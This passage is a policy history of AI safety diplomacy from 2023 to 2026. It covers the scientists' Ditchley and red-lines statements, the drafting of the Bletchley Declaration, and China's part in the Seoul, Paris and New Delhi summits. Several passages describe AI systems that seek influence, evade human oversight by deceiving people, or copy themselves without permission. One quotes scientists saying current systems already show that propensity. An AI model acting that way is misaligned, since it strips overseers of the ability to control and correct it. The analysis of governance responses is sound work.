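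Under these recommendations, independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security as well as the safety of its models. Security matters because thieves who copied a model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave. Officials could compare those predictions with the systems' actual behavior to see how well a company understood its own product. According to Concordia AI, China already required algorithm registration and security reviews, but these did not focus on frontier safety.

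The strictest proposal was to set red lines and require operators to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. The signatories left the lines to be defined later. In the English text, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. In the Chinese text, which is firmer, developers "must" (*bixu*, 必须) prove this to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*, 批准), which amounts to a licence. In the press release, Russell said that developers who could not provide such evidence "cannot build or deploy their systems."

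The signatories asked governments to cooperate on creating and preserving the ability to shut systems down, but they did not say how cooperation would make it possible to shut down a model that people had already downloaded. A regulator would have to find machines in many countries, including some places where no friendly government has authority.

Finally, they called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Unlike registration and audits, the spending target was an appeal to companies, with no penalty for those that ignored it. A company could also easily meet it by relabelling existing work, since making a chatbot more reliable can be called either safety research or product development.

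### Who signed, and what the *Financial Times* reported

Just before the Bletchley summit opened, the *Financial Times* reported that several Chinese academics attending it had signed a statement warning that AI "will" pose an existential risk. According to the newspaper, the group wanted an international regulatory body and wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety. The report named Yao and mentioned registration, auditing and instant shutdown procedures. These details and the phrase about the coming decades show that the text was the Ditchley statement.

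Neither published version contains the two phrases that caused the confusion. The signatories called for "an international coordination process" in English and for *guoji xietiao guocheng* (国际协调过程), which means the same, in Chinese. The fraction is one third in both versions. *Managing AI Risks* also gives one third, so the newspaper can't have taken its 30 per cent from that paper. An earlier draft might explain the differences, but loose paraphrase is the simpler explanation. The reporter may have had the Chinese text, because in it AI "will" (*jiang*, 将) pose an existential risk, while in the English it only "may".

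Rounding a third down to 30 per cent makes little difference, but turning a process into a regulatory body makes a large one, because only a regulator has powers over those it regulates. The signatories wanted national regulators to have such powers. They proposed registration and audits "in domestic regulation" and did not ask for a treaty.

It is also hard to confirm that the signatories attended the summit, as they were described as doing. Four of the nineteen worked at institutions in China: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang at the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chaired. Of these institutions, only the Chinese Academy of Sciences is on the list of confirmed organisations in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The list does not name individuals, so some of the others may have attended in another capacity.

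Nobody signed on behalf of a government. The closest to a serving official was Karine Perset, whose name appears without an affiliation. According to the organisers' *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, she worked on AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries that does not include China. Sana Khareghani used to run the British government's Office for AI. Although the four signatories from Chinese institutions did not sign on Beijing's behalf, they would probably not have signed anything they expected it to resent.

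### The two proposals beside American and European rules

The *Financial Times* judged the scientists' proposals more focused on existential risk than either President Joe Biden's executive order on AI or the European Union's proposed AI Act. That was fair, though Biden's order dealt with extreme risk more directly than the comparison implies. He signed it on 30 October, the day before the Ditchley statement appeared. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception.

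The order gave American officials a legal definition that covered loss of control and a threshold they could apply before training began. But it did not require companies to get approval before building or releasing a model, and it set no red lines.

The EU's AI law was still a draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for others, such as hiring and policing, so a system's risk level depended mainly on its use. That approach fits general-purpose models badly, since the same model can write advertisements and help someone make a weapon. In June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed duties for developers of the large models that underlie many products, including registration in an EU database, but negotiators had not yet agreed on them. The final law, adopted in 2024, added special obligations for the models that pose the greatest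 risks.

| | Global AI Governance Initiative | Ditchley statement | US executive order | Draft EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in October 2023 | Chinese government policy, not binding | Opinion of nineteen individuals | In force for companies under US law | Under negotiation; binding once adopted |
| Extreme risk | Human control required; no extinction | Existential risk from misuse and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | No separate category for loss of control |
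| Checks on the strongest models | Testing by risk level, with no threshold | Registration, audits, proof of safety to regulators | Reports on training and tests above a computing threshold | Parliament wanted registration and risk reduction |
| Stopping a dangerous system | No provision | Immediate shutdown of all copies | No general shutdown power | Withdrawal of non-compliant products from the market |
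| International body | UN discussions on an institution | A coordination process | None | None |

The Chinese government went further than the scientists on international institutions, since it was willing to discuss a UN body while they asked only for coordination. The scientists went much further on control of the technology. Still, the two proposals were more compatible than these differences suggest, because Beijing could have adopted registration, audits and even the red lines through its own regulators without giving up any sovereignty. It would have had more trouble with the statement's treatment of open-source models, which the signatories wanted to track and, if necessary, switch off, while the ministry wanted to spread them.

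The American order went further than both in setting binding rules, though only for companies subject to American law. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of the four proposed an international obligation to prevent existential risk.

### What became of them

In early November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards and promoting it at major events, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. By July 2025, when China published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a world AI organisation, the Initiative had become the usual starting point for Chinese diplomacy on AI, and ministers still cited it.

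The scientists kept meeting, and their demands on governments grew. In Beijing in March 2024, they defined the red lines that they had left undefined at Ditchley. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about any of these. Under its proposals, governments could now base registration on computing power as well as capability, since a model is difficult to judge before training.

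The Beijing signatories also asked for multilateral institutions "with enforcement mechanisms". They wanted countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met common standards. Five months earlier, the *Financial Times* had mistakenly attributed a proposal for a similar international regulatory body to the Ditchley group. The audit requirement conflicts with the Initiative far more sharply than anything in the Ditchley statement does, because a country that failed the audit would face the kind of barrier China opposes.

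Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and some British government officials were among the 24 signatories, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about them, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials or mention any commitment, so the enthusiasm may have been only politeness towards a visiting delegation.

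At a third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed national AI safety authorities that would register systems and agree on red lines, and an international body to coordinate them, as Meaghan Tobin reported in the *New York Times*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about AI safety had begun among China's technical elite and appeared to be gaining ground in top policy circles. The dialogues may have helped, but their effect is hard to isolate because the Chinese scientists who took part were also advising officials at home. Yao later became a leading figure in China's AI safety institute.

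In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had previously treated loss of control only as a future danger, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interpreted the change in tone as a sign of greater urgency. The scientists asked for red lines that countries could verify, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

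The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to more immediate dangers, and its statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, backed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks the world should prepare for, and does not mention existential risk.

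## November 2023: negotiating the Bletchley Declaration with China

Britain first described its AI summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", which seemed to exclude China. But when the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that day. The declaration was the first text from the AI summits, and so the first that China could have influenced.

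### Britain's invitation and its critics

James Cleverly visited Beijing on 30 August, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years, and said that isolating China would be a mistake. On 18 September, China Daily ran an editorial headlined *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), which suggests that a partial invitation would have displeased Chinese commentators. Cleverly announced China's invitation to the summit the next day. According to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* (2023), he said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it chose to "exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech".

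The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a researcher in the British parliament on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. The invitation did not settle what China would attend, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said Britain was still "working through" the question, according to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023). Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representatives for the summit, were responsible for settling it. They had begun formal talks with other countries in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and The Independent reported that they were discussing the details with China among others.

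Ministers repeated Cleverly's argument. Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, told Parliament in a written answer that inviting China was "in our national interest". According to City A.M.'s *UK minister*, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said it "would not be safe" for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another.

People outside government had more tactical reasons for including China. Some of those quoted in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* thought the summit might be a brief opportunity to do so, because China was likely to be absent from discussions at the OECD and the Group of Seven (G7) and its AI policy might be easy to influence only for a time. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) added a motive that ministers did not advertise. Several G7 leaders were going to miss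 the summit, and a Chinese delegation would help Britain present itself as a leader in AI governance.

The strongest opposition to inviting China came from Sunak's own Conservative Party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to cancel the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and that the worries that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should have applied to the invitation too. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But another Conservative critic of Beijing, Bob Seely of the foreign affairs committee, called the invitation "broadly good news", while warning that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

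In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted the same day that he could not be certain China would attend. Four days later, Chatham House wrote that China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing late, particularly after the new American chip controls.

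### What is known about the second day

China's participation was more limited than the invitation had suggested. Forrest and Devlin reported before the summit that Britain would invite Chinese officials to the first day only. On the first day, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters reported on 2 November that the second day's talks had not included China's representatives.

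A day later, Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) that, according to China's science ministry, Wu had been present on the second day after all. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that Wu was in the closed-door meetings of government leaders.

The main evidence that Wu attended on 2 November is his own ministry's statement, which Britain neither confirmed nor denied. He was certainly missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters suggested that protocol may have been part of the reason, since Wu was junior to guests such as the American vice-president. Britain had planned for Sunak to lead a small group that day and for Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, to lead ministerial talks. Most of the accounts would be consistent if Wu joined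 Donelan's meeting and not Sunak's, but that is a guess.

China did not join the day's main agreement, which was on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments would share the results, if they could do so safely, with other countries where companies were going to deploy the models. All ten companies were American, British or French. The Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent were also at the summit, according to Concordia AI, which attended.

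Seventeen other countries at the summit, including India, Brazil and Switzerland, are also absent from the agreement, but none of them had an AI industry comparable to China's. The participants spoke of collaborating with governments "with aligned interests", which sounds like a polite way of excluding others. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China did not support the agreement, so it isn't clear whether Beijing rejected it or never had the chance to accept.

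### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu had asked for a testing system the day before, in an opening-session speech that largely summarized the two-week-old Global AI Governance Initiative. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him calling for testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels" and, in the next sentence, saying, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control."

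Both phrases come almost word for word from the Initiative, except that Wu said "we", which could include governments as well as developers. In the news reports, he does not explain how people might lose control or who would check that they had kept it, and he does not mention extinction. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation said AI governance bears on "the fate of all of humanity" and asked countries to give development and security equal importance.

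Much of the speech was about access to AI. According to Reuters, Wu said that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size, and called for cooperation to share knowledge and make AI technologies widely available. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw two disagreements with the United States in these remarks. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that Wu was defending the open release of AI models, which benefits China, just as some in the West were turning against it. Drexel also took the line about equal rights as an allusion to American chip controls.

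Wu also wanted developing countries to have more say. The *China Daily* report *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) presents this as one of his main points. The demand also suited China's preference for the United Nations over a summit whose guest list Britain had drawn up.

Wu was more cautious about institutions than the Initiative, which had mentioned an international "institution". He offered to contribute to an "international mechanism" and to "a governance framework based on wide consensus", according to the official translation quoted in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). "Mechanism" was China's older and weaker term. The choice of word may mean little, since Wu came from the science ministry and spoke briefly, but he did not ask the governments present for a regulator.

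Yi Zeng, a scientist and one of the Ditchley signatories, was the only Chinese participant with a formal role in the discussions. He chaired a roundtable on unpredictable leaps in AI capability, which raised a problem with the open release that Wu had just defended. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of summaries discussed with each chair, an openly released model cannot be withdrawn once someone discovers that it is dangerous. The roundtable also wanted the benefits of openness to be weighed.

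### From the October draft to the final text

By the time Wu spoke, officials had agreed the declaration. Britain had sent the invited governments a draft dated 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by the 25th. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg article, quoted parts of that draft. Comparing those parts with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows how they changed.

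| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weight given to misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
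| Where that harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| Measuring safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |

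The first change matters most. In the draft, British officials described a machine that pursues power for itself at people's expense, which is the scenario behind most arguments that AI could permanently displace humanity. The declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" can include that scenario, because a system that seeks power against its makers' wishes is not doing what they intended. But it can equally mean a program that misunderstands an instruction. A government could therefore sign the declaration without accepting that AI might ever act against people for its own ends.

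Most of the other edits also softened the text. The word "dangerous" appears four times in the passages Bloomberg quoted but not in the declaration. "Must" became "should", and the risks of misuse and loss of control were no longer listed first.

The final text kept the word "catastrophic", though, and the phrase "either deliberate or unintentional", so the governments accepted that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. In a later paragraph, they also asked developers to guard against "issues of control". The text therefore retains the scale of the possible disaster but is much vaguer about how AI might cause it.

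The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration or in the parts of the draft that Bloomberg quoted, so there is no sign that anyone had to remove them. Speaking for himself on 26 October, Sunak did quote the scientists' one-sentence statement on extinction, but he then told his audience that this was not a risk to lose sleep over.

### How far China shaped the declaration

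None of these sources attributes any of the changes to China. Milligan and Deutsch reported requests from the European Commission but none from China. The Commission wanted a process for international cooperation on frontier safety, and a text that fit the EU's own AI legislation, with attention to cyberattacks and to advanced systems escaping control. Xinhua wrote only that the Chinese delegation had promoted the Initiative and taken part in discussions, though Chinese state media would have had good reason to publicize a diplomatic success.

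Matt Clifford would know more than most about what China asked for. Schneider (2024), in *Matt Clifford on China, AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, introduced an interview with him by promising "surprising commonalities in China's perspectives on AI safety". Such common ground helps to explain why China could sign, but it doesn't show that China influenced the text, because neither China nor Britain had to persuade the other to include a sentence they already agreed on.

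The other arguments for Chinese influence are inferences from the wording. The Bletchley Declaration says twice that policies may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a freedom China had insisted on at the Security Council in July. It also mentions "classifications and categorisations of risk", which resembles the Initiative's call to manage AI by tier and category. Governments also promised to help developing countries with "AI capacity building", bridge the digital divide and address "the development gap", all regular themes of Chinese diplomacy.

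Each of these passages could have come from a participant other than China. The European Union's draft AI law also sorted systems by risk, and the Commission wanted a text that matched it. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also attended the summit and had at least as much interest in development as China. Britain announced an £80 million programme with partners to support AI in Africa, so it had little need for China to raise the subject. Bloomberg's report also doesn't show whether these passages were added during the final negotiations or were already in the draft on 16 October.

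Western governments also used cautious language in the summit's testing agreement, which a similar group of officials produced without needing China's signature. The agreement left room for national discretion. Governments would act "depending on their circumstances" and in line with "locally applicable legal frameworks", and would look to support testing in developing countries. The agreement describes capabilities as "potentially harmful", never as dangerous, and does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The comparison is only a rough check on whether China's involvement explains the declaration's wording, because the testing agreement built on a declaration that China had already endorsed.

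The declaration's omissions are further evidence against a large Chinese role. It includes none of China's most distinctive requests, which were for UN leadership, equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology and an end to unilateral restrictions on supply. Its only mention of the United Nations concerns the UN's development goals, and the governments planned to continue through "existing international fora" and more AI safety summits. The text China signed also refers to "human rights and fundamental freedoms", which Chinese negotiators would probably not have proposed.

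The Initiative itself appears in a separate document, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which lists it among national and regional projects, including a South Korean proposal and an African strategy. Britain wrote that summary alone, so listing the Initiative there did not commit other governments to it.

Even if China asked for nothing, British officials might well have softened phrases they expected Beijing to dislike, because Sunak had defended the invitation against his own party and did not know whether China would attend. The line about machines seeking influence is a plausible candidate, since no Chinese government document up to then had described AI as having aims of its own. But China had called for human control for years, and many others doubted the power-seeking scenario. One of the summit's roundtables, chaired by Singapore's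 communications minister, concluded that it was "unclear whether we could ever develop systems" that would substantially evade human control. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI.

China probably had a small influence on the Bletchley text, mostly because Britain wanted its agreement. There is a better case that Britain influenced China. In October, China's foreign ministry had written of "unpredictable risks" and listed familiar kinds of misuse. Two weeks later, China endorsed a sentence drafted by Britain, which said that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, even by accident.

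### Why nobody agreed on a treaty or a regulator

Britain did not want either. In his speech before the summit, Sunak said that his government's answer to AI risk was "not to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks, followed by a report from an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He got both, and all the countries present, including China, welcomed the report. Quartz noted that Britain had no plans for specific AI legislation even at home.

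Sunak's reasoning has some force, since negotiators who disagree about a danger will struggle to agree on inspections for it. But Britain was open to some treaties on AI. In the Chair's Summary, it welcomed negotiations at the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, on a treaty covering AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was unwilling to start negotiating one on frontier AI with a much wider and less friendly group of countries.

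The Americans were no keener. Raimondo praised the voluntary commitments her government had obtained from American companies and announced a national safety institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris offered American action as an example for others. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Henshall that there was "a lot of hope" in the US government that export restrictions would be enough. A treaty to limit frontier AI would have required Washington to treat China as a partner two weeks after tightening those restrictions.

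According to the Chair's Summary of the Bletchley summit, "multiple participants" suggested that governments would have to put voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Someone proposed treating models as dangerous until their developers proved them safe, with "gates" to pass before release. This is close to what the Ditchley scientists wanted. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control discussed pausing some aspects of frontier development. Britain named none of the speakers and left these ideas for later summits. If Chinese officials had been pressing for binding rules, one would expect their proposals to appear among these remarks, but the remarks fit the scientists and campaigners who attended at least as well as any government.

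In the reported parts of Wu's speech, China did not ask the summit for a treaty, and it preferred to discuss institutions at the United Nations. None of the most powerful governments proposed binding rules at Bletchley Park.

### Whether China's signature mattered

Truss had written before the summit that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there, given its attitude to international law. The declaration gave China almost nothing to break, since the governments only resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate". Her objection would be more serious for a treaty. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, had a similar concern about all the signatories. She approved of the declaration's goals but hoped that the next summit would give them "real teeth".

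Drexel suspected that China might gain from joining discussions of AI safety even if its leaders weren't worried, for instance by giving its own developers more time. He said American diplomats had often found that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. He also thought the United States was acting as a rival, and described its chip controls as "something close to economic war". He thought China might push for strict international rules if its leaders decided that they could not keep up with American AI, because such rules would hold back the United States. In that case, a Chinese call for binding limits would be poor evidence that Beijing feared the technology.

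The summit's defenders gave reasons for including China that did not depend on trusting it. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that China's presence was important because China and the United States were the two main developers of frontier models. Rules that bound only one of them would leave the other free to build whatever the rules forbade. Donelan compared AI to climate change, where countries acting alone cannot get the result they want. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, saw the declaration itself as a sign of progress.

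Trager pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported although they were enemies. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, but it came with inspections, and the Bletchley Declaration did not. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he credited Britain with a more modest achievement, a continuing forum that included China instead of another version of the G7.

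In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, published in October 2024, Singer called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He reported that Chinese leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley's role and that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since the summit. Bletchley may have helped make the subject respectable in Beijing, but Chinese scientists had begun pressing it before the summit, and AI systems had improved a great deal since. Praising a non-binding declaration also commits a government to very little. The testing agreement could have shown how much China was prepared to do, because joining it would have meant opening Chinese models to outside evaluation, but China was not part of it.

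## Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, 2024 to 2026: what China signed

China signed the main text of the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, as it had at Bletchley Park. It did not sign in Seoul in 2024, where ministers wrote the most detailed warning about loss of control of any of the summits. The New Delhi declaration, which China, the United States, Britain and the European Union all endorsed, contains no such warning and does not use the words "risk" or "safety".

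### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit consisted of two meetings. On 21 May, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders. Ministers met in person the next day. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The leaders agreed a declaration and an annex on safety science. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024) and the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) list the same ten countries and the European Union as parties. China's absence from both texts is weak evidence of its views, since it had no seat at the session. The annex was also partly about linking national AI safety institutes, and China had no counterpart until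 2025.

The ministers' statement is better evidence, because Chinese officials were at the meeting. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that such risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

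The word "propensity" means that a system tends to evade oversight, not merely that it could. Six months after negotiators dropped the line about influence-seeking AI from the draft Bletchley Declaration, ministers from most of the same countries accepted a similar statement.

The ministers proposed that governments agree on thresholds by defining which capabilities could do severe harm and deciding at what level a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. Assessments could take account of how well a model's safeguards resist attack, who would use the model and what larger system it would be part of. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on proposals before the next summit, in France. They also recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous models developed in their countries. These commitments were not binding, but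 they come closer to outlining a rule than any other summit text.

China is not among the signatories of the ministerial statement listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* or in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japanese ministry also lists nineteen governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and China is the only one that did not adopt the statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives had signed "ministerial and business statements". It was right about business, but both official lists contradict it on the ministerial statement.

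Neither ministry explained why China did not sign. The UK government said that China had attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, but did not name the Chinese officials or give their rank. The government also said it looked forward to "continued engagement". The next day a junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, told Parliament that "the same countries" had come together again after Bletchley, but did not mention that China hadn't signed (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

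One possible reason is that Beijing had little part in the drafting. The ministers wrote that they were building on priorities "discussed on day 1", when China was not present. Beijing may also have disliked the passages on outside evaluation, or on cooperation between safety institutes founded by its rivals. The references to human rights are a less likely obstacle, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley.

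If the hosts presented China with a nearly finished text, its absence is weak evidence of anything. If Chinese officials read the paragraph on systems that evade human oversight and refused to endorse it, that would be strong evidence against the idea that China wants international rules on loss of control. Neither government has published anything that establishes which of these happened.

Other Chinese participants were more forthcoming. Concordia AI later reported that its head, Brian Tse, told the ministers they urgently needed to agree on red lines. He proposed a testing network covering every major centre of frontier AI development, so that a dangerous capability would be detected wherever it first appeared. Crossing a threshold would trigger a prepared response, which could include compulsory safety research and human oversight until developers had proved the system safe. Tse was one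 of ten invited speakers from universities and civil society and did not represent the Chinese government.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI also made a promise that Beijing had not. It was one of sixteen companies that signed a set of voluntary commitments, as reported in SCMP's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). The companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds that each company could set for itself.

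### Paris, February 2025

China sent a much more senior delegate to Paris than to Bletchley Park, where a vice-minister had represented it. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member, attended as Xi Jinping's "special representative", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the change a significant elevation of China's diplomatic engagement. Courtesy to France may partly explain the choice, since Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* connects the visit with a joint statement from Xi's trip to France in May 2024.

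Zhang's rank was more notable than his message. In the version published by China's State Council (2025), he said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements" in AI. The Chinese word usually translated as "security" here, *anquan* (安全), also means "safety", so the phrase could cover anything from data leaks to loss of control over AI. China Daily reported that he asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits widely and improve global governance. He also mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative.

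Published accounts of Zhang's speech include no warning about loss of control and no request for a treaty. Three weeks earlier, in Davos, a more senior vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, had warned against unrestrained competition in AI. Zhang had the authority to repeat that warning to the national leaders in his audience, but he seems to have preferred a gentler speech. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events there, describes the government delegation as "quite low-key". Chinese experts launched China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes at one of those events.

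The summit's text was also mildly worded. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) begins with a note that it covers only civil uses of AI. The signatories set six priorities, including narrower digital divides, environmental sustainability and more coordination of international governance. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in The Wire's *Paris AI Summit India Urges Global Standards*).

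Safety had become one of seven adjectives in the Paris statement. The statement's six priorities did not include catastrophic harm, the evasion of human oversight, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Concordia AI found that the statement mostly championed development and treated safety and trust as conditions for getting the most out of AI. Concordia AI also judged that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those of Bletchley and Seoul. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, likewise reported that discussion of AI's risks had been "sidelined".

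China was one of about 60 countries that signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain refused (RTHK, 2025), though both had signed the stronger texts at Bletchley and Seoul. According to The Wire, the British prime minister's office said it "hadn't been able to agree on all parts" of the statement and would sign only what served the national interest. A British spokesperson also said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. At least part of Britain's objection, then, was that the statement was too weak.

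The United States objected for the opposite reason. According to The Wire, an unnamed official told the *Financial Times* that the United States disagreed with the wording on international governance. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what American officials said openly a year later. In his speech, Vice-President J.D. Vance promised to keep American AI the "gold standard worldwide".

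China had little reason to refuse. Signing did not commit it to anything that would have slowed its developers, and several of the statement's priorities matched the Global AI Governance Initiative. Signing was also useful to China. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) reports that state media presented America's absence as proof that China's own initiative had become more relevant.

Within two days of the Paris signing, China's ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, used the text's promise of open and inclusive AI to argue against restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek. South Korea was stopping its government agencies from using DeepSeek because of concerns about data leaks. Dai pointed out that South Korea had signed the Paris text too, according to Lokmat Times' *Chinese envoy cites South Korea's AI Action Summit action amid DeepSeek row* (2025).

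### New Delhi, February 2026

The next summit, in New Delhi, was the first in a developing country, and China sent a smaller delegation. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led it, returning China's representation to the rank it had sent to Bletchley Park. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Washington think tank IAPS, found China "noticeably more muted" than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements. It suggested that the Chinese New Year holiday may have kept people at home. Reports before the summit had indicated that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion.

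Chen told the plenary session that AI brings opportunities but also "risks and challenges that must be navigated together", according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings* (2026), a report by I-AIIG, an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In this account, he did not specify the risks. He promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative and a UN resolution on capacity-building, and promised support for AI in developing countries. IAPS adds that he praised open-source AI but did not mention the world AI organisation that China had proposed seven months earlier.

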